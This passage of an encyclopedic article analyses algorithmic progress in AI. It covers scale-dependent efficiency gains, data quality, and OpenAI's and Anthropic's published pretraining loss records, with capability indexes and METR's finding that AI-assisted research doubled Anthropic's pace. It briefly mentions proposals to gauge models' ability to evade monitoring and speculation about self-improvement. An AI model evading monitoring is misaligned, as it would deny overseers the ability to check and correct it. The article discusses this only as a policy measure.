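| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Everything else, mostly mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |

A total gain of 3,360-fold is 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 10.3 of them, or 88%, compared with 89% in the first version of the paper. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues and most discussions of the paper still give the total as 6,930-fold.

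The revised total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times as large. Better data, tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference, as could an error in either number. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 in the paper's sensitivity checks, and the 22,000 was extrapolated from a rate rather than measured.

The total gain also depends on how much training compute is taken to represent 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a figure taken from a trend through notable models of all kinds. The largest training runs were already far bigger. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, used about 600 times as many operations, and the same formulas would give a larger gain at that scale.

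### A smooth trend without new ideas

If budgets grow at a steady rate, a single invention whose benefit depends on scale can produce a steady efficiency trend. These experiments show how large that effect could be. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers would change if their budgets grew 4.2-fold a year and their design stayed the same. Efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the mixture-of-experts saving stays at a factor of two.

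The revised exponents give similar results. For the switch to the Transformer alone, the yearly rise is 49% if the LSTM's compute grows 4.2-fold a year and 75% if the Transformer's compute grows at that rate.

Holding compute fixed removes the effect of growing budgets. Forethought does this for 2017 to 2025, using figures from the first version of the paper. Over those years, the gain at the growing compute frontier is 21,400-fold, which is a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it is only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Even the 13-month figure is misleading, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. The fixed-compute figure is also rather uncertain, because the first version of the paper put progress at that compute budget at about 20-fold, less than Moore's law would give in ten years.

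Byrnes argues that the eight-month halving time in the 2024 language study mostly reflects growth in the compute used for training. A reader of the essay objected that the study includes many Transformers of different dates and sizes, so if later ones were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression should attribute their lower loss to compute and find no progress after 2018. The objection is right in principle, but the study's preferred formula used the same exponents for Transformers and other models, and compute grew along with the date in its data. The regression could therefore easily have attributed to time an improvement that came from Transformers' steeper scaling with compute. A version with separate exponents for Transformers did fit slightly better.

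### How far the lines can stretch

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the argument persuasive but calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments stop at 10^18 operations, and the paper extends the results to 10^23. A gap that widens with scale among tiny models might stop widening among large ones. Ho was told that the experiments were so small because the team had little compute.

The LSTM line is less well supported by data than the Transformer line. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations. An LSTM that needs 29 times the Transformer's 3 × 10^16 operations would use almost 9 × 10^17, so even the 29-fold gap seems to depend on extending the line beyond the data. In the first version, the researchers also fitted their lines only to points above 10^16 operations, so the LSTM's slope would rest on less than a tenfold range of compute.

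Small errors in that slope greatly change the estimated advantage of the Transformer. With the fitted exponents, the advantage grows 87-fold over five orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 16-fold.

The LSTMs may not have had the best possible settings, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM line, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between LSTMs and Transformers at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off before their main comparison, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope.

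Recurrent networks can also scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out such descendants because they wanted a baseline from 2012. That is the right choice for studying the history of the field, but the xLSTM result confirms how much the measured gain depends on the baseline.

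Some of the omissions would strengthen the case for scale-dependence. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one study that puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates disagree widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. In a discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's own summary of its work, a reader explains that many comparisons understate the gain because they give mixture-of-experts models and ordinary Transformers the same amount of text, although mixture-of-experts models need more per active parameter. With the right amount for each, the reader puts the gain at 3- to 6-fold.

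Other omissions have the opposite effect. The original total left out longer context and many smaller inventions, yet it came within a factor of about three of the 22,000. Byrnes inferred that something else in the accounting must be slightly too high, and the total was later revised downwards, which is consistent with that suspicion. In the LessWrong forum discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, another reader called the match too good. A coauthor replied that the match was never the main result. Even if the total had missed by a factor of ten, a modest difference in exponents would still make the gain depend on scale.

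The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range tested, but much weaker evidence about its size at the frontier. They also don't test two possible sources of large gains, training data and post-training.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Llama 2 might still do better on obscure web content, such as old forum posts, which no benchmark covers.

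Millidge also points to spending on data. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as Millidge can tell, from large AI developers. This spending is evidence that developers think data matters, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits having no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new model recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

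In 2026, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. All models shared a tokenizer and a context length. Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, because loss would have favoured models whose training text resembled the test text.

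At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap considerably. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe on the newest data gained only 1.57-fold a year over the oldest recipe on the oldest data, or about 15-fold in six years. In the ablations, too, improvements gained less together than their separate effects would suggest.

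Newer datasets did not always bring gains. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose, and training on legal and scientific text does little to improve performance on it. They expect very different results on tests of coding or problem-solving.

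The gains from filtering data also depend on scale, but unlike the Transformer's, they may shrink as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this on models trained on image-caption pairs. At the smallest training budget, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. As the budget grew towards 20 times that size, strict filtering lost its advantage because the model saw the same few examples repeatedly. Forethought cites later work which found that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best.

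The 12-fold gain may therefore shrink at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which, for larger runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations, most web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the best had a claimed tenfold gain. But Patel and Han tested mainly different selections from the same web pages, and did not test synthetic text or material written by paid experts, which are central to Millidge's case.

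The better of the two explanations depends partly on how performance is measured. The 22,000-fold figure is based on loss on fixed collections of text. Better training data lowers that loss less unless it resembles the test text, so the growing advantage of the Transformer is the more natural explanation. Data that teaches the skills in a benchmark raises scores on it, so data should explain more of the gains estimated from benchmark scores.

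Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that better data and improvements that require more training compute both matter, but doubts that either fully explains the measured gains. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains, which counts somewhat against the data explanation. But capabilities improved in the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data might explain and compute-dependent improvements can't.

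It is hard to identify the source of a gain afterwards. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 Google DeepMind model, matched two 2023 model families on a commonsense test with roughly a tenth of their compute. Nothing in the published method obviously explains this. Byrnes suggests the difference came from the data, because Gopher's developers had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the others. Byrnes concedes that better-tuned settings could also explain the result, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check.

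### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, divides the sources of progress more finely:

| Source | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, then perhaps 10× since 2018 |
| Methods that allow longer context | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimization for particular chips and set-ups | 3× to 20× for a given set-up, with a ceiling |
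| Better data | Important for benchmarks, but no general figure |
| Reasoning, training on human feedback, use of images | Not really measurable as efficiency |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the threefold or tenfold yearly rates in other estimates. Byrnes guesses at what makes up the difference using nanochat, Karpathy's program that beat GPT-2's score for about one six-hundredth of the original cost. The proposed split is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimization and 8-fold from data, which Byrnes chose so that the factors multiply to 600. Excluding hardware and optimization leaves a 40-fold gain, and data accounts for a little over half of that on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han's later experiment gave data a somewhat larger share.

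The work in the optimization row can take a lot of engineering and still barely change the trend. Chips can't be more than 100% busy, so these savings can't compound forever, and developers have to repeat much of the work whenever they move to newer chips or larger clusters. Another reader collected figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025, which show chips working at 30% to 55% of their top speed, with no lasting rise. Byrnes suspects that some higher estimates of progress, including Dario Amodei's of fourfold a year, double-count by treating the work of staying at that level on a larger cluster as an efficiency gain and also counting the larger cluster as extra compute.

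Post-training, which covers most of the last row, still lacks an experiment like those for the Transformer or for web data. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on reasoning to depend strongly on scale, because training can reward a model only after it solves some problems by itself, which small models rarely do. This would be difficult to test because post-training comes after every other stage, so its results depend on all the earlier choices of data and design. Its greatest benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

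## Loss records and internal indexes released by AI companies

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models going back several years. AI companies had closely guarded these figures, so outsiders had to infer progress at the frontier from benchmark scores and guesses about compute. The loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with a steady exponential trend. But OpenAI didn't publish the training compute behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from efficiency gains.

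### Thirteen models and one body of code

Pachocki released OpenAI's record on 22 November and acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and newer models have gone below 0.8. The model that began to produce major results in mathematics is at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among about 2.1. A compressor built on the 0.76 model would store the same code in 23% less space than one built on GPT-3.5. Code is much more predictable than the web text of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the target loss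 is equivalent to guessing among 27 tokens.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and has nearly the same loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a somewhat lower loss. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large.

Cotra and Denain calculated the rates for METR, 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, by fitting two connected straight lines to the record. Their fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model and makes the second rate 7.1 times the first. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten. Because the first line is nearly flat, small changes in its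 slope change the ratio a lot. A slope of 0.032 would give a ratio of 5, and a slope of 0.012 would give 13. The trend accelerates with any of these ratios.

### Steady growth predicts a slowdown

A straight line on a graph of loss is not what a steady exponential in effective compute would produce. Suppose effective compute grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years it has grown by a factor of e^(g·t). The scaling law then gives

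L − E = (L₀ − E)·e^(−a·g·t)

where L₀ is the loss at the start, E is the floor and a is the scaling exponent. The speed at which the loss falls is

a·g·(L − E)

If effective compute grows by the same percentage each year, the loss falls by a constant fraction of its remaining distance to the floor, so it falls by less each year. A loss that falls along a straight line therefore implies that the growth rate of effective compute is increasing.

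A sevenfold steeper fall therefore requires more than a sevenfold rise in g. If a typical loss was 0.91 before the break and 0.84 after it, g must have risen by a factor of 7.1 × 0.91/0.84 ≈ 7.7 with no floor. With a floor of 0.5, the distances from the floor are 0.41 and 0.34, and the factor is about 8.6. The exponent cancels out as long as it stayed the same.

The yearly growth factor calculated from g depends on the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.054 from the 2020 scaling-law study, effective compute grew about 1.6-fold a year before the break and 31-fold a year after it. With an exponent of 0.08, it grew about 1.4-fold and 10-fold a year. Nobody has published the right exponent for OpenAI's code, so these figures are only rough estimates.

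The low figure, growth of 1.6-fold a year, is more surprising than the high one. Training compute alone grew about fourfold a year for notable models, and most estimates put efficiency gains at a further threefold a year or more. Growth of only 1.6-fold a year would mean that OpenAI's pretraining fell well behind the rest of the field for most of three years.

For comparison, if the loss had fallen by the same percentage every year from 0.99 in November 2022 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, it would have fallen by 6.4% a year. This calculation ignores the floor.

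| Model | Date | Loss at a steady pace | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.81 | about 0.9 |
| Model with the mathematics results | Autumn 2026 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first and last rows match because the steady path runs through them. In between, OpenAI was far ahead of the path with GPT-4, level with it in mid-2024 and far behind it by the end of 2025. It then caught up in less than a year. On this view, the average pace over four years was unremarkable and only the timing was unusual. But the comparison stops in the middle of a steep fall, so it is unclear whether the fall will end once OpenAI has caught up.

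### A backlog of improvements

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, which gw describes as close to common knowledge. Research continued in the meantime. Around March 2026, almost exactly where the METR fit bends, the company finished a model known as Spud, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more computing available than its last successful pretraining runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leaves enough time for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

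gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status. It explains the flat stretch and the steep one together, and it needs no change in how fast researchers find improvements. Its weak point is the evidence, which consists of press reports and a remark from an executive with a model to promote.

If gw is right, the record is a poor measure of the rate of efficiency gains in any one year. Improvements found in 2024 and 2025 would appear in the record only in 2026, when OpenAI used them in a full-size run. The ImageNet series had the same problem on a smaller scale. Larger budgets, which aren't efficiency gains, would also account for part of the fall.

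### Could the shape be an artefact?

Some of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large as that of the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. When a tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the model has more to predict in each one, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code as a whole equally well.

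If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, an improvement of roughly 0.05 over GPT-4 that doesn't appear in the record. Spreading that improvement over the slow years would steepen their slope and reduce the acceleration from sevenfold to about fourfold. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The true saving on this code could be larger or smaller than 5%, or OpenAI may have already made the correction. The company could resolve this uncertainty by reporting loss per character.

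The philosopher Toby Ord raises the broader concern that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of how it was measured. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of held-out code. A small sample is less of a problem here than in most surveys, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard file raises all the scores. The greater risk is that the text suits some models more than others. Recent models have trained on much more code, as Ord also pointed out, so their scores on code may have improved faster than their general ability to predict text. And if OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output would predict it more accurately.

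Ivanov tested part of this on 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov measured their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, using only material that appeared after every model's training cutoff, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were closely correlated, and choosing one over another barely changed the results. This makes the code explanation less likely, although a company could still have a codebase that its own models predict unusually well. Mowshowitz also doubts that the curve is an artefact.

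The most useful missing number is training compute. Raschka reads the record as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, and wants the same losses plotted against FLOP. If the 2026 models lie on the same scaling curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the loss fell because of more compute. If they lie well below that curve, it fell because of better methods or data. To show whether the improvements came from a backlog or from faster research, OpenAI would also have to disclose when it found each one, for example by dating the small experiments that first showed a benefit.

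Without such disclosures, outsiders will have to judge from the next few models whether OpenAI was only catching up. If it was, its loss should soon go back to falling by about 0.05 a year, the steady pace from the table. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace, more than a year at 0.05 a year, and nearly three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

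### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss record, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's index of general capability.

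Anthropic measures its models' loss on its own code, so the same loss value means something different at each company. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. METR made that comparison in an update to its November analysis. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

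This is roughly what gw's account predicts, because a company that never stalled has no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. The finding also makes it unlikely that OpenAI's tokenizer explains everything. However, OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster too. Larger budgets or faster research at both companies could explain that. Both companies also measure loss on their own code, so a measurement problem specific to code could affect both curves.

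The only public information about those budgets comes from Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that people overestimate the compute behind Claude and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. These include models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. A developer who started at that level and increased compute fourfold each year, the growth rate for notable models, would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the autumn of 2026.

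The statement suggests that Anthropic got much of its progress from efficiency gains, since it reached the frontier with budgets that were modest for the time. The statement isn't enough to calculate a rate, which would require a figure for each model, including the earlier ones. McCandlish gave only an upper limit for most of one year's releases, and the unreleased models with the lowest losses may have used more.

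### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The dispute with Pachocki is about policy. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to wait at each one until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss barely registers the benefits of reinforcement learning, and the published numbers bear this out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them beside Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

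| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki's post also notes that chains of reasoning don't lower a model's loss. The test scores one prediction at a time, so the model has no chance to reason first.

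Companies can also change a model's loss without changing what it can do, by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model never writes the letter Z, so it assigns Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite however capable the model is. This matters more for a limit than for the historical record, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to distort its old losses.

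Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Open-weight models allow a partial estimate of how much progress a loss record misses, because anyone can measure their losses. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the version before post-training). The formula explains 90% of the variation in the scores.

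Among models with the same loss, meaning they were equally good at predicting text, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best open-weight reasoning models, which improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov thinks better post-training is the main reason scores rose even with the loss held fixed.

As Ivanov says, the estimate may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which might raise benchmark scores more than it lowers the loss. Limiting the analysis to a single developer's models changed the result more than other checks did, though every interval still included 52%. Even so, a record of pretraining loss probably leaves out a large part of recent progress.

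### The change of slope in 2024

Capability scores had started rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

Epoch AI judged curves by their predictions, because almost any flexible curve will fit past data better than a straight line. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, ranging from a constant rate to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process until it reached the end of the record.

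For three of the four measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI selected the models in different ways. Several smoothly accelerating curves also gave good predictions, so the data can't exclude a gradual speed-up that merely coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024.

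WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for these conditions with reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Because their content overlaps, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated tests.

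The ECI's points come from a statistical formula, so the step from 130 to 140 may not represent the same practical improvement as the step from 140 to 150. A bend in the ECI reflects benchmark performance as that formula measures it. If the formula stretches or compresses part of the scale, the rate of improvement will seem to change even if it hasn't.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic and a steady index at Google

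METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first outside investigation of a company's pace of progress with broad access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR interviewed staff and saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, unreleased models' scores, and analyses of how much AI sped up the work. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in AI research probably caused most of the speedup.

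Doubling the pace of capability progress takes much more than doubling the yearly efficiency gain. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed when they converted capability into compute, it requires squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. A company whose effective compute had grown tenfold a year would now need 100-fold growth a year. Training compute accounts for some of that growth, but METR's public findings don't include the share.

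The public can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

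The remaining public evidence is mainly the AECI graph, which can be read in more than one way. The released models alone could show a single jump at the first model in Mythos, a larger class of Claude, and no other change. With unreleased models included, the slope after the break is about 1.9 times the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. A one-time gain from building a larger model doesn't mean research has sped up, so dprkay's version leaves a smaller acceleration to explain.

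*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, raises a different challenge by separating the ECI by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models put it in the lead, so its trend became the trend of the whole frontier. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024. It sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the two accelerations did not combine to make frontier progress four times as fast as before.

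Hardly anyone attributes the 2024 change to AI doing research, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. nostalgebraist reasonably asks why the same change at Anthropic should need a new explanation, when Anthropic could have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. A single trend line through the best models from any company can be misleading, because it can bend when the leader changes even if no company changed its pace.

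The Sonnet scores are some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), with nearly the same pretraining loss. That is a gain of 15 points a year, about Anthropic's average pace before the break. Anthropic was therefore already getting large gains from post-training well before late 2025, though a much bigger investment in reinforcement learning could still have come later.

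A late move to reinforcement learning could explain the bend in the capability index. Anthropic's loss record provides a more independent check, because reinforcement learning hardly changes the loss. If Anthropic's loss really did fall faster during 2026, the change must have some other cause. METR describes the bend in the loss as unclear, though, so the record offers only modest support for a broader speed-up.

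In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to take a different view in an interview published in late November. He called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements can both be true if the index responds slowly, but Google has not published enough for outsiders to check.

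Internal data can also suggest that capability scores are too generous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from ECI scores and METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the prediction was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a difference in level isn't surprising, but the slower growth suggests that some of the steady rise in benchmark scores doesn't carry over to ordinary work, though four months is a very short record.

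### Why loss and capability scores disagree

A sudden drop in loss should have made capability scores jump. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would raise scores by about 56 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates the frontier's long-run pace at 16.6 points a year. One pair of models is weak evidence for the ratio, but the true gain per unit of loss would have to be several times smaller for the change to go unnoticed.

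Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The MCI appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Three of the METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends on how well it predicts each token and how well it uses many tokens in a row, for example to plan, check its work and try again. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Models can write as much as they need on the ECI and the MCI, so both kinds of progress count towards their scores. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, its models' scores could have risen steadily throughout.

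The published figures fit the first half of this account well. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, while the score rose by 22 points in less than a year. The second half requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining recovered, which looks like a convenient coincidence. The timing would be easier to explain if OpenAI moved some of its limited researchers and computing from reasoning to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

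Benchmarks that limit how much a model may write before answering would test METR's explanation directly. If it is right, scores without any written reasoning should have stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then risen sharply in 2026, in line with the loss record. If those scores also show no sharp rise, the sudden fall in loss either made little difference to what the models can do or was partly an artefact of OpenAI's test code.

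## Growth in researchers, funding and computing

The resources used in AI research grew at very different rates throughout the years that the efficiency studies cover. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to eightfold a year, private investment grew by about a third a year, and the number of AI papers grew by about 9% a year. Whether these inputs grew faster than efficiency therefore depends on which one is counted.

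### Papers, conferences and patents

Paper counts are the longest consistent record of growth. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists about 102,000 English-language AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year, doubling about every eight years. Growth was 6.3% in the final year, compared with an average of 9.1% over the previous ten. The trend is close to exponential, though it may have slowed at the end.

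The paper count gives a minor paper the same weight as the one that introduced the Transformer. It also covers much more than training efficiency. About 118,000 of the 2024 papers dealt with computer vision and 53,000 with natural language processing (one paper can have several labels), and most of them probably had nothing to do with making training more efficient.

A more serious problem with counting papers is that companies publish less than they used to. Academic institutions produced 68% of the 2024 papers and industry 11%, yet industry built 92% of the notable AI models released in 2025. The number of industry papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. If the people who find the largest efficiency gains keep them secret, the number of papers can grow more slowly even as research speeds up.

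Attendance at 16 major AI conferences reached 101,000 in 2025, including 26,000 at the largest, NeurIPS. A researcher who goes to three of them counts three times, and the total includes online participants. ICML's attendance jumped in 2021 because the conference took place online that year. Growth in the total partly reflects the spread of online attendance.

Stanford HAI also counts individual authors and inventors. In 2025 there were about 520,000 across 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States. The count excludes China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialities, so this count is also far too broad. It covers only one year, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

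Long-run averages can mislead, as they do for AI patents. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, growth that Stanford HAI calls exponential. Growth averaged 30% a year up to 2023 but was only 8% in 2024. China accounts for about three-quarters of the grants, so the total depends heavily on one country's patent system.

### Staff at the leading companies

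Headcounts at the companies that train the largest models are a closer measure of the number of relevant researchers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grew by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind.

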